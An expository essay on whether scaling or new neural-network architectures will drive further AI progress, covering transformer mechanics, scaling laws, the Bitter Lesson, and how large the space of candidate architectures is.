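# Scaling versus new architectures as the route to more capable AI, and how finite the search for architectures is

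## Scaling, architectures and the three claims

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means making a neural network larger and training it on more data with more computation, while keeping its design, or architecture, broadly the same. Nearly all of today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use one architecture, the transformer, which dates from 2017. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), attributes the recent success of AI to scaling without qualification. Researchers disagree about whether scaling will be enough from here on. Some expect larger transformers to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do most intellectual work as well as a person can. Others think researchers must first find a different architecture, in which case it matters a great deal how long the search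 would take.

### Compute, parameters and data

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. During training, a program runs the network over a large amount of text and repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

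Three quantities give the size of such a run: the number of parameters $P$, the number of training tokens $D$, and the training compute $C$, which is the total count of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives the relation between them as

$$C \approx 6PD.$$

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. When the network computes a prediction, each parameter takes part in two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes another four. As the online textbook How To Scale Your Model explains in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, this is because every matrix multiplication then requires two derivatives, one with respect to the weights and one with respect to the inputs. Training a network of 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about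 $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, put the training compute of its larger model at $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Inside Privacy, in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, relays an estimate that the largest training runs of 2025 probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, more than four million times as much. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or compute, persuaded developers to spend on this scale.

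### One layer of a transformer

An architecture specifies which operations a network performs and how they connect, but not the network's weights, training data or training method. Two networks can have the same $P$, $D$ and $C$ and still differ in architecture.

In a transformer, each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer takes its input from these vectors, computes a result and adds it back to them, so later layers can use what earlier layers produced. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own. The original transformer had 512 numbers per token and six layers in each of its two halves; GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers.

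A layer has two parts, and the attention part comes first. Its job is to move information between tokens. From each token's vector it computes three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token up to that point, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and puts out the average of the values under those weights:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

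Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices, softmax turns scores into weights, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word is more likely to be "are" than "is". The token "cabinet" doesn't indicate this, but an attention head can pass along the information that "keys" is plural. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model without any attention predicts the next token from the current one alone, so it can at best learn patterns such as "Obama" tending to follow "Barack".

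The feed-forward block comes next and treats each token separately. It expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original), sets the negative entries to zero, and shrinks it back. Then the next layer begins. Many recent models replace this single block with a mixture of experts, which is a large set of feed-forward blocks with a small routing network that picks a few of them for each token. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* gives the example of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The number of parameters can therefore grow much faster than the compute.

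The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which led language modelling before the transformer, works through a text one token at a time. Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, write its core as

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,z_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\,\psi(c_t).$$

The cell state $c_t$ is the memory after token $t$, and $z_t$ is the new content. The forget gate $f_t$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory stays; the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content enters; the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory, after being squashed by the function $\psi$, goes into the output $h_t$. This memory has a fixed size and must hold everything from the text that the network will need later. Pöppel and colleagues list three weaknesses of the LSTM. It has trouble replacing a stored item when a better one appears. It has limited storage capacity, which results in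 poor predictions of rare words. And its steps can't be computed in parallel, because the gates at each step depend on the output of the previous step.

The lack of parallelism has as much to do with hardware as with intelligence. For a text of $n$ tokens, Vaswani and colleagues calculated, a recurrent layer such as an LSTM needs on the order of $n$ operations one after another, while an attention layer needs a constant number. For short texts attention even costs less in total: about $n^2 d$ operations against $n d^2$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, so attention is cheaper whenever the text has fewer tokens than a vector has entries. Graphics processors do very many multiplications at once, and the transformer could put them to use. This already makes trouble for anyone who wants to set scaling against architecture, since a large part of the transformer's merit was that it made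 scaling practical. (Nor is the handicap permanent. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, report that a modernised LSTM holds its own at billions of parameters.)

Attention has drawbacks too. It compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. How To Scale Your Model calculates that, in training, the comparisons outweigh the rest of the arithmetic only once the text has more than about eight times as many tokens as a vector has entries, which for a large model means some 64,000 tokens. When the model is in use, the main problem is memory. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, a transformer that is producing text stores them in a KV cache, and it reads the whole cache again for each new token. The cache grows with the text, whereas an LSTM's memory stays the same size. Raschka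 calculates that Qwen3 8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, needs 144 KiB per token, or about 4.5 GiB for a text of 32,768 tokens, and as much again for every further user with a text of that length.

### Four sources of progress

Since 2017, developers have changed the scale, architecture, training methods and data of AI models. Discussions of AI progress often treat changes in training methods or data as changes in scale or architecture.

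Architecture appears to have changed least. Raschka remarks on how similar DeepSeek V3 still is in structure to GPT-2, from 2019, despite refinements to its parts. Training methods have changed a good deal. Developers used to rely almost entirely on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. They now follow it with long stages of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The resulting models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so extra compute at the time of use also improves their answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many developers have adopted this practice. Genewein and colleagues add that the stages after the initial general pretraining have started to match and overtake it in compute use.

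Data is the source of progress that people most easily overlook. GPT-2's training set held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025 the open datasets drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and their makers trained classifiers to pick out the text that improves a model most. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* finds that this change contributed more than changes in model design over the same years, though it warns against concluding that the work on models hardly mattered. Beren (2025) argues with fewer reservations in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data has "utterly dwarfed" most of the celebrated improvements in algorithms. His experience in the field gives the claim some weight, but he doesn't measure the effect. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho (2026) suggests that "algorithmic progress"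 is probably a misnomer, because researchers use it for any fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and better data produces such a fall just as better algorithms do.

So "scaling versus architecture" is a poor way to divide the field. If those were the only two options, we would have to credit architecture with every gain that size could not explain, and take every failure of a large model as a sign that the transformer had reached its limit. Reasoning models are a counterexample, because developers made them by changing how they trained transformers and how long they let them run, without changing the architecture. The four sources also overlap. Reinforcement learning is a method, but it uses compute like any other training, and a mixture of experts is an architectural change whose purpose is a larger model. All four changed at the same time, so their past contributions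 are hard to separate neatly. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* acknowledges this difficulty in its estimates for compute and algorithms.

### The three claims

With these terms in hand, the argument under examination runs as follows.

1. Scaling is the main driver of progress in AI.
2. If scaling falls short, the missing architecture lies in a limited search space, which researchers and their machines will have explored within about a decade.
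3. The effort to build agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, use tools and act on the results, gives developers the motive to search.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes much the same argument. It predicts that developers will stay with language models for as long as more scale brings better results, and that if scaling stops helping, they will spend a few confused months trying out proposals "that they already have lying around" before scaling resumes. The essay does not, however, claim that the number of possible proposals is limited.

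The scaling claim has a version about the past and a version about the future, and a critic can fully accept the first while rejecting the second. The version about the past is true if most of the gains would vanish when newer designs, data and methods were used with the old amount of compute. Comparisons at equal compute would count against it if they showed that those newer ingredients produced most of the gains. The comparison is complicated because the value of some improvements itself grows with compute, and MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains to improvements of that kind. The version about the future also requires that returns to compute hold up and that developers can keep finding the chips, power and data. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade,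 and report a fairly broad consensus that the present approach will not reach human-level AGI without additions.

The limited-space claim requires more than a finite space, since the number of programs below any given length is also finite but far too large to search. First, the number of designs worth trying must be small relative to the number that people and machines can test in ten years. Second, a test at an affordable size must be enough to reveal a good design, which is doubtful if the design's advantage appears only at great scale. Third, the space must contain the design researchers are looking for. They could test every sensible combination of attention, recurrence and expert routing by 2036 and still lack an operation that nobody had thought to include.

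Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. They class continual learning (lasting learning from experience after deployment) and near-unlimited context as evolutions, because large communities already work on them with frontier models. They class completely novel architectures as paradigm shifts, which they judge near impossible to predict. The limited-space claim is fairly plausible for the evolutions. For the paradigm shifts, their judgement means that nobody has put a bound on the space, though it does not show that the space is large. Astral Codex Ten's guess at the timing does not help here, because it is based on how long ago the last big discoveries came and would be the same whether the space were small or endless.

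The agent claim starts from a real limitation of current models. An agent that works for hours builds up a long record of what it has done. The KV cache grows with every token of that record, and because the weights stay frozen, the agent keeps nothing once the record is gone. Genewein and colleagues list longer context, continual learning and robust decision-making in interactive environments among the ingredients that developers are "frantically" trying to add. For these needs to drive a search for architectures, the obstacles must lie in the architecture, and simpler remedies must fail, such as better training, retrieval of stored notes, or better software around the model (its harness). Continued improvement in agents built on modified transformers would count against the claim, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes substantial progress on agents that carry out longer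 tasks. The agent claim is also in tension with the scaling claim. According to Astral Codex Ten, the leading laboratories will not risk a new paradigm while scaling works. If so, the better scaling works for agents, the less motive laboratories have to look for a new architecture, and even a strong motive would not guarantee that they could find one.

One can therefore hold any of the three claims without the others. Some investors and researchers already do, judging by *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer. The researchers it describes accept that scaling has worked, but are betting on world models (learned simulations of an environment), neurosymbolic AI (neural networks combined with explicit rules) or pure reinforcement learning. Their position doesn't require the alternatives to be few. Pure reinforcement learning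 is a way of training an architecture rather than an architecture itself, so if that bet proved right, even a complete search of architectures could miss the answer.

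## Arguments that scale matters more than design

The case for scale starts from a regularity in measurements. Researchers score a language model by its loss: for every token of a test text they take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, compute its negative logarithm, and average the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their losses with a single formula. With $P$ for parameters and $D$ for training tokens, as before (the paper itself writes $N$ for parameters), the formula is

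$$L(P,D)=E+\frac{A}{P^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

The constant $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly arbitrary. For example, the words "My sister's name is" don't determine the name that follows. The second term is the extra loss from having only $P$ parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only $D$ tokens. $A$ and $B$ set how large these losses are, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how fast they shrink as $P$ and $D$ grow. All five constants come from curve fitting.

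### What ten times more compute buys

The published fit turned out to be faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a graph, found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and arrived at

$$L = 1.8172+\frac{482.01}{P^{0.3478}}+\frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}.$$

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about $5.9\times10^{23}$ operations. The table gives this model's loss under the corrected formula, and the loss for two ways of using ten times as much compute.

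| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the compute, split evenly | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.921 |
| Ten times the compute, all on size | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0752 | 1.929 |

With an even split, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.053, or 2.7 per cent. The geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. The improvement is small relative to the total loss because most of that loss is $E$, which no model can remove. The removable part falls by a third. Halving it takes about fifty times the compute, and halving it again requires multiplying the compute by about fifty once more.

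How close models are to the floor is less certain than the decimals suggest. Besiroglu and colleagues give $E$ a standard error of 0.03, which is more than half the improvement from the tenfold increase. An older law, from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, has no floor. They found the loss proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, so that each tenfold increase in compute would cut the whole loss by 11 per cent, but added that the curve must flatten eventually. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* points out that the two laws behave alike within a certain range and differ only in the limit. So the curves can't show where progress in prediction will end.

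The two papers also disagreed on how to divide a budget. Kaplan and colleagues, at OpenAI, concluded in 2020 that most extra compute should go into size, with parameters growing as $C^{0.73}$ and data as $C^{0.27}$. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, concluded in 2022 that the two should grow equally. They tested this by training Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the table's first row, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. Hoffmann's team attributed the disagreement partly to the way Kaplan's team had measured short training runs. Kaplan's team had taken those results from the middle of longer runs, before the learning rate had come down, which made short runs look worse than they were. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same compute and basic architecture,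 so a large gain came from a better training recipe alone.

Both papers are also dated. Beren Millidge writes in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) that nobody pretrains on web text in Chinchilla's manner any more, and that reinforcement learning still has no scaling law that is as widely accepted. Developers often train small models on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a small model is cheap to run. People who say that "scaling laws" guarantee further progress are usually stretching a result about pretraining loss to cover several other kinds of spending.

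Kaplan and colleagues also found that changing the shape of their transformers hardly affected the loss when the number of parameters was held fixed. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), an earlier essay by Millidge, suggests that this is because the shape of the scaling curve comes mainly from the data. Natural text contains a few regularities that help with nearly every prediction and an endless tail of rarer ones. If the $k$-th most useful regularity lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $1/k^{1+a}$, and a network with $P$ parameters can learn roughly the first $P$ of them, the remaining loss is the sum of the contributions from all the others. That sum is roughly proportional to $1/P^{a}$, which is the size penalty in the formula. Any network that can learn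 the regularities in order of usefulness would trace the same kind of curve.

The phrase "any network able to" is important. Changing depth and width alters only a transformer's proportions. When Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, a different kind of network, the LSTMs did as well on tokens near the beginning of a passage but fell behind on later ones. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) reports work in which the coefficients of the scaling law varied significantly between architectures. Millidge also accepts that design matters, and holds that a sufficiently expressive design gives a power law, that better designs improve its coefficients, and that a poor one may do worse than a power law. Design therefore determines how much a model gains from each unit of compute and whether the scaling curve continues.

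### The Bitter Lesson

The scaling laws concern one kind of network over a few years. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws on seventy years of AI research to argue that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reasons that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan projects as if the supply were constant. Within one project, the quickest way to improve a system is to build in what people already know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, much more computation becomes available, and the hand-built knowledge makes the system less able to use it.

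Sutton's examples follow this pattern. Computer-chess researchers put their understanding of the game into programs, but in 1997 a system built on massive search beat the world champion. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from self-play. Speech researchers in the 1970s built systems that encoded knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and these lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. In vision, neural networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed edge detectors. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover structure, and that search and learning are the two that seem to scale without limit.

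The essay leaves room for architecture to matter, though people often cite it as if it didn't. Sutton tells researchers to prefer designs that keep improving as computation grows, and somebody has to find those designs. His account of vision keeps convolution, which builds in the assumption that the same pattern may appear anywhere in an image. His evidence is also a selection of successes. It gives good reason to distrust a proposal that builds in a theory of grammar or space, but little help in choosing between attention and recurrent memory, since both are general methods that learn. Sutton also wants systems that can discover as people do, rather than systems that contain what people have discovered, and a network trained on a large amount of human writing arguably fits the second description better.

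### The scaling hypothesis

In 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern responded to GPT-3 with *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that turns this general preference into a prediction about neural networks. It begins with GPT-3's surprising ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Nobody had built this ability into GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2 but much the same in design.

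Gwern explains this by describing what a network must learn as it gets better at predicting text. Random guessing has an error of 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers the error to about 5 bits, learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together lowers it to a little under 3. Near 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense. After that, harder skills reduce the error only slightly. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", rather than guessing, lowers it by less than 0.02 bits. People reach about 0.7 bits. Gwern argues that the remaining gap between the best models and people must therefore come from difficult skills, such as following an argument, knowing that water in a freezer doesn't melt, or tracking what each person at a dinner party wants, so small gains late in training could be worth more than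 large gains early on.

Gwern argues that a small network trained briefly will memorise sums, because a list of tens of thousands of them may take up no more room in the network than a procedure for addition. But no list covers all the arithmetic on the internet, and with enough varied data the procedure becomes the more compact way to predict. From this he derives what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have a scalable architecture they can apply fairly uniformly, they need only train ever larger networks, and ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to fit the data. On the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind at the time, researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, although each piece can then scale.

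The argument shows what perfect prediction would require better than it shows that training will get there, as Gwern acknowledges. He calls the reasoning logically impeccable but never found it convincing, because the necessary text might not exist, the networks might spend all their capacity on surface facts, or abstraction might need "an entirely different architecture". He changed his mind after seeing what GPT-3 could do, so the case depends on that observation more than on the reasoning. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) argues that an experiment can refute the claim that error falls as a power of compute, but not the claim that new abilities will appear as error falls, because the second claim doesn't specify which abilities or when. I would add that the strong hypothesis takes a scalable architecture for granted, so a failure of transformers would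 not refute it either; its defenders could reply that the right architecture was still missing.

A further argument, from 2022, is that the transformer won partly through an accident of timing. Transformers came early and were easy to train in parallel, so once they had succeeded, the industry had little reason to explore anything else. Their parts also seem replaceable, since GPT-3 dropped one half of the original design and BERT, a Google model for analysing text, dropped the other. By 2022 a recurrent network without attention had apparently matched transformers of similar size. If several architectures can reach the same level of ability, a dead end in one won't delay the field for long, because researchers will switch to another. Gwern had already guessed that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, at greater expense, and the modernised LSTMs described earlier lend this some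 support.

The argument needs two qualifications. The old LSTM was not just slow but also had trouble with later tokens. And a substitute that matches the transformer today may stall where the transformer does. If the data determines the shape of the curve, as Millidge holds, interchangeable designs will run short of useful text at about the same point. Switching designs could therefore avoid a flaw specific to attention, but not a limit that all the candidates share.

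### Architecture as the removal of bottlenecks

In August 2026 Millidge proposed a view of architecture that fits both Sutton's lesson and the evidence that design matters. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* calls scaling "not an operation but a regime". Making a network bigger usually fails, and succeeds only when several other things already work: a training objective that the network can't satisfy by a shortcut, data with ever finer structure to learn, an architecture that can represent that structure and stay numerically stable, an optimiser that keeps making progress, and the machinery to run it all. Any one of these can be the bottleneck. On this view, the main purpose of architecture research is to remove whatever stops the next increase in scale from improving the network, and a lower loss at a fixed size is often a by-product.

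Residual connections are the clearest example. Training sends a correction signal, the gradient, backwards through the layers, and without residual connections each layer multiplies it. If every layer multiplies the signal by 0.9, about 0.003 per cent is left after 100 layers; if every layer multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. Either way, a deep network can't learn. A residual connection adds each layer's result to a running sum, the residual stream, which gives the signal a direct path past the layer. This only postpones the problem, because the sum grows with depth and later layers have less and less influence on it.

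The second example is QK-norm, a remedy for attention scores that grow too large. An attention head concentrates on one token by giving it a much higher score than the others, and training achieves this by making the queries and keys longer. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a lead of 10 points becomes a ratio of about 22,000 to 1. In large models, the scores can grow until they overflow the computer's number format or the loss suddenly jumps. QK-norm rescales queries and keys to a standard length before comparing them. It makes little difference to the loss of a small model, but large models need it to train stably. Anyone who chose components by their effect in small experiments would have had no reason to keep it.

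Hyperconnections address a bottleneck in the residual stream, where everything one layer passes to later layers has to fit into a single vector per token. Widening that vector would normally mean widening every layer, which would take much more computation. Hyperconnections instead keep several streams side by side. Learned weights blend them into one vector of ordinary width before a layer, and other learned weights distribute the layer's result among the streams afterwards. This gives the model more working memory without a matching increase in computation. The growing amount of computation that attention needs on long texts is a harder problem. Sparse attention reduces it, but nobody has removed it without giving something up.

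On this account, much of the opposition between scale and design disappears, because compute produced the gains but earlier design work made that compute usable. Millidge reads the Bitter Lesson as a forecast that, as compute gets cheaper, the most valuable research methods will be those that open up the scaling regime or keep a network inside it. This also explains why the field came to scaling so late, even though enlarging a network is an obvious experiment. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers before the 2020s were looking for architectural changes. If Millidge is right, they had good reason, since enlarging their existing networks would mostly have given disappointing results.

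The account comes from a practitioner who warns that much of it is tacit knowledge. It is also easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because almost any component that survives can be said to have removed some bottleneck. A better test would be to name the next bottleneck first and then see whether removing it extends the curve. The account also leaves open how many bottlenecks remain and whether engineers can remove them all by changing parts of a transformer, so those who expect more from scale and those who want a new architecture can both accept it and still disagree on these questions.

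### Prediction error and useful ability

Scaling laws predict the loss on a body of text, but developers want models that write programs and prove theorems. A network trained on raw web text first learns what is common there, such as forum styles and celebrity gossip, to use Millidge's examples. Serious mathematics is so rare in that text that a network learns it only at enormous size. The loss can therefore keep falling smoothly while the skill developers want hardly improves. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 transformers to track how gaps in performance between different kinds of text change with scale, because the overall trend obscures them.

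Defenders of scale can reply that developers choose the data, and that training on text rich in mathematics and code moves the wanted regularities up the list, so a much smaller network can learn them. But that reply credits the improvement to better data rather than to scale, as Millidge's essay on data progress did. Defenders can also cite Gwern's pronoun example to argue that a tiny fall in loss can conceal a large gain in understanding. That is true, but it supports the critic's point that the loss doesn't show how large the gain is.

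### A fixed amount of computation per token

Another objection is that a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a fixed number of successive steps before it must produce the next token. Some problems, such as long division, need more steps as they get larger. For any given transformer, there are therefore numbers too large for it to divide in a single pass, however well developers train it. Scaling up adds layers, which raises this limit but doesn't remove it.

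The reply is that the model needn't answer in a single pass. If it writes out its working, each new token brings another pass through all the layers, and that pass can read the intermediate results already written, so the text serves as a memory that the layers lack. A network with 96 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of working can chain together up to 96,000 layer steps, and a longer problem can have longer working. This answers the objection about what transformers can compute in principle, without a new architecture. In practice, the model must still learn to break a problem into useful steps, an early mistake can spoil the later ones, and longer working takes more compute and enlarges the KV cache.

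### Learning from little data

The objection that AI learns inefficiently is harder to answer. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum essay from November 2025, defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little data, and compares people with AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. Even a human professional who somehow played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have played for only 23 years, so the person learns more than 2,500 times faster. After training, AlphaStar's weights stayed fixed, while its opponents could study it and adapt. The essay adds that more data can't close this gap everywhere, because for many skills the data doesn't exist. Hardly any recordings of psychotherapy sessions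 are available, for instance.

One can object to the choice of AlphaStar, which learned a single game with no general knowledge to draw on. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a handful of examples because it had already been trained on so much text. It would be fairer to compare how a person and a pretrained model learn a new skill. Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given loss, which suggests that scale itself might close the gap.

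The corrected Chinchilla formula, a version of the best-known scaling law, suggests that making models larger would close only a small part of the gap between the amount of text that models and people need to learn from, which is a thousandfold or more. Even a model with unlimited parameters, and so no size penalty, would need about 190 billion tokens to match the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model in the table. That is roughly a sevenfold saving on 1.4 trillion. The calculation goes far beyond the models that the formula was fitted to, and it covers only pretraining. People can reason well without reading trillions of words, so far more efficient learning is possible, which is a reason to look for better methods. These might not have to include a new architecture, since a better training method might do as well.

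Defenders of scale can still argue that the inefficiency doesn't matter where data is plentiful or a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Their argument is weaker for work in which examples are few and circumstances keep changing, because a model with frozen weights doesn't retain what it learns there.

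## Arguments about how many architectures are left to try

If a new architecture is necessary, the time it takes to find one depends partly on how many candidates there are. The limited-space claim is that there are few enough to work through in about ten years. The claim has no standard statement. Writers have defended parts of it in essays and forum debates, and they mean different things when they treat the space of architectures as finite.

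### Three meanings of "finite"

The number of architectures is finite in the weakest sense because an architecture is a piece of code, and only so many pieces of code exist below any given length. A file of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, so there are $2^{8000}$ such files, a number with 2,409 digits. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are too many for anyone to go through to find the rest.

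In a second sense, the number of architectures is the number of ways to combine known parts. This is closer to what researchers do, since most papers reuse earlier techniques. If each layer of a 64-layer model can be either full attention or a recurrent layer with a fixed-size memory, there are $2^{64}$ possible designs, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$. A million machines that each tested one design per second would need more than 580,000 years to test them all. But people who build such mixed models usually pick a short pattern of layers and repeat it. If a four-layer pattern repeats 16 times, there are only four choices to make, so there are $2^4=16$ designs. With five types of layer to choose from, there are $5^4=625$.

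| What the designer chooses in a 64-layer model | Designs with two layer types | Designs with five layer types |
|---|---|---|
| The type of every layer separately | $1.8\times10^{19}$ | $5.4\times10^{44}$ |
| Only how many layers there are of each type | 65 | 814,385 |
| A four-layer pattern, repeated 16 times | 16 | 625 |
| The same, ignoring where in the pattern the model starts | 6 | 165 |

All these rows describe the same kind of model, so the count depends almost entirely on how much regularity one assumes. The count also grows quickly as options are added. Ten yes-or-no decisions about the inside of a layer, such as whether to rescale the queries and keys, turn 625 designs into 640,000. Adding a sixth type of layer instead raises 625 to 1,296, so more than half of the designs would be new, and a complete search of the original 625 would give no hint of them.

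The third meaning counts only designs that differ in what they achieve at scale. Two networks that reach the same abilities with the same compute count as one, however different their code. For example, Kaplan and colleagues found that a few wide layers do nearly as well as many narrow ones, so many designs that differ only in this way would count as one. If only the share of attention layers matters, the $1.8\times10^{19}$ arrangements reduce to 65, and a few dozen experiments would map them.

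Only this last meaning supports the limited-space claim. There are too many short programs to search, and the combinations of known parts may lack a part that researchers need. But if only a modest number of designs differ at scale, a decade of experiments could sample every kind. Nobody can count the kinds beforehand, because researchers need the experiments to find out whether two designs differ at scale. Researchers can also group designs wrongly if they rely on small experiments, as they would with models that differ only in QK-norm.

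### Why a large space can be easy to search

Even a correct count wouldn't tell us how long the search will take. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all designs would do the job and that researchers test designs at random. Their chance of finding at least one in $n$ tests is

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

and the size of the space hardly enters into it. If one in a thousand of the $1.8\times10^{19}$ designs is good, researchers need 1,000 tests on average, and 3,000 tests give them a 95 per cent chance. If exactly one of the 625 repeated patterns is good, they need 313 tests on average. The small space has about $3\times10^{16}$ times fewer designs and is only about three times easier to search.

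Whether partly correct designs score better matters even more. Suppose each of a design's 64 layers can be one of two types, and the design works only when all 64 are right. If every correct layer improves the score, researchers can change one layer at a time, keep what helps, and finish within 65 tests. If the score stays flat until all 64 are right, they need about $9\times10^{18}$ tests on average to search the same space.

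The more compute it takes to test an architecture, the fewer architectures anyone can test. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the best known way to turn a compute budget into ability is to train one big model rather than millions of tiny ones with slightly different architectures. If so, a laboratory that wants the best model this year has good reason to spend little on searching for new architectures.

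People who say few architectures are left and people who say the possibilities are endless may both be counting the wrong thing. Their arguments are more useful as evidence about how common good designs are and whether researchers can work toward them step by step.

### Five building blocks

The most specific conjecture on the optimistic side is that about five core types of network block would be enough for AGI, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It followed the arrival of Mamba, a selective state-space model, which is a recurrent network that selects token by token what to keep in a memory of fixed size. Transformer and Mamba blocks would be two of the five types, and a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between objects, would probably be another. Developers would add a few dozen classical algorithms, such as search and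 dynamic programming, to direct the networks, and a dozen or two tools, such as a physics simulator and a theorem prover. The resulting system would fall short of the best possible efficiency, but probably by less than a factor of ten. Developers who had invested heavily in these parts would then have little reason to replace them.

The argument is that a handful of blocks might cover everything a general system needs, if each is the best at one side of an important trade-off. A transformer is good at using everything in its context, and a block like Mamba is good at compressing a long history. No block can be best at both, and early hybrids of the two did better than either alone.

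This is plausible for attention and recurrence, but it doesn't yield the number five, because nobody has listed the trade-offs. A short list of parts can still allow many designs. Choosing which of 24 classical algorithms to include allows 16.8 million combinations, before anyone decides how to connect them. The conjecture would support the limited-space claim in another way. If it's true, the design researchers want is made of parts they already have or will soon have, but the two sides disagree about whether that's the case.

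### Close cousins

Transformers and recurrent networks (RNNs) appear to be interchangeable, which is another ground for optimism. A commenter on the March 2023 forum post *Want to predict/explain/control the output of GPT-4?* calls transformers "basically better-optimized RNNs". (The commenter is probably Gwern, judging by a reference to their own writing on the scaling hypothesis.) On this view, the assumptions built into today's architectures stop mattering at quite modest scales, as long as signals and gradients can pass through the layers intact. Successful designs end up much the same, despite the many different ways designs can fail. For example, deep stacks of plain fully connected layers once seemed hopeless, but according to the commenter they only needed normalisation to compete.

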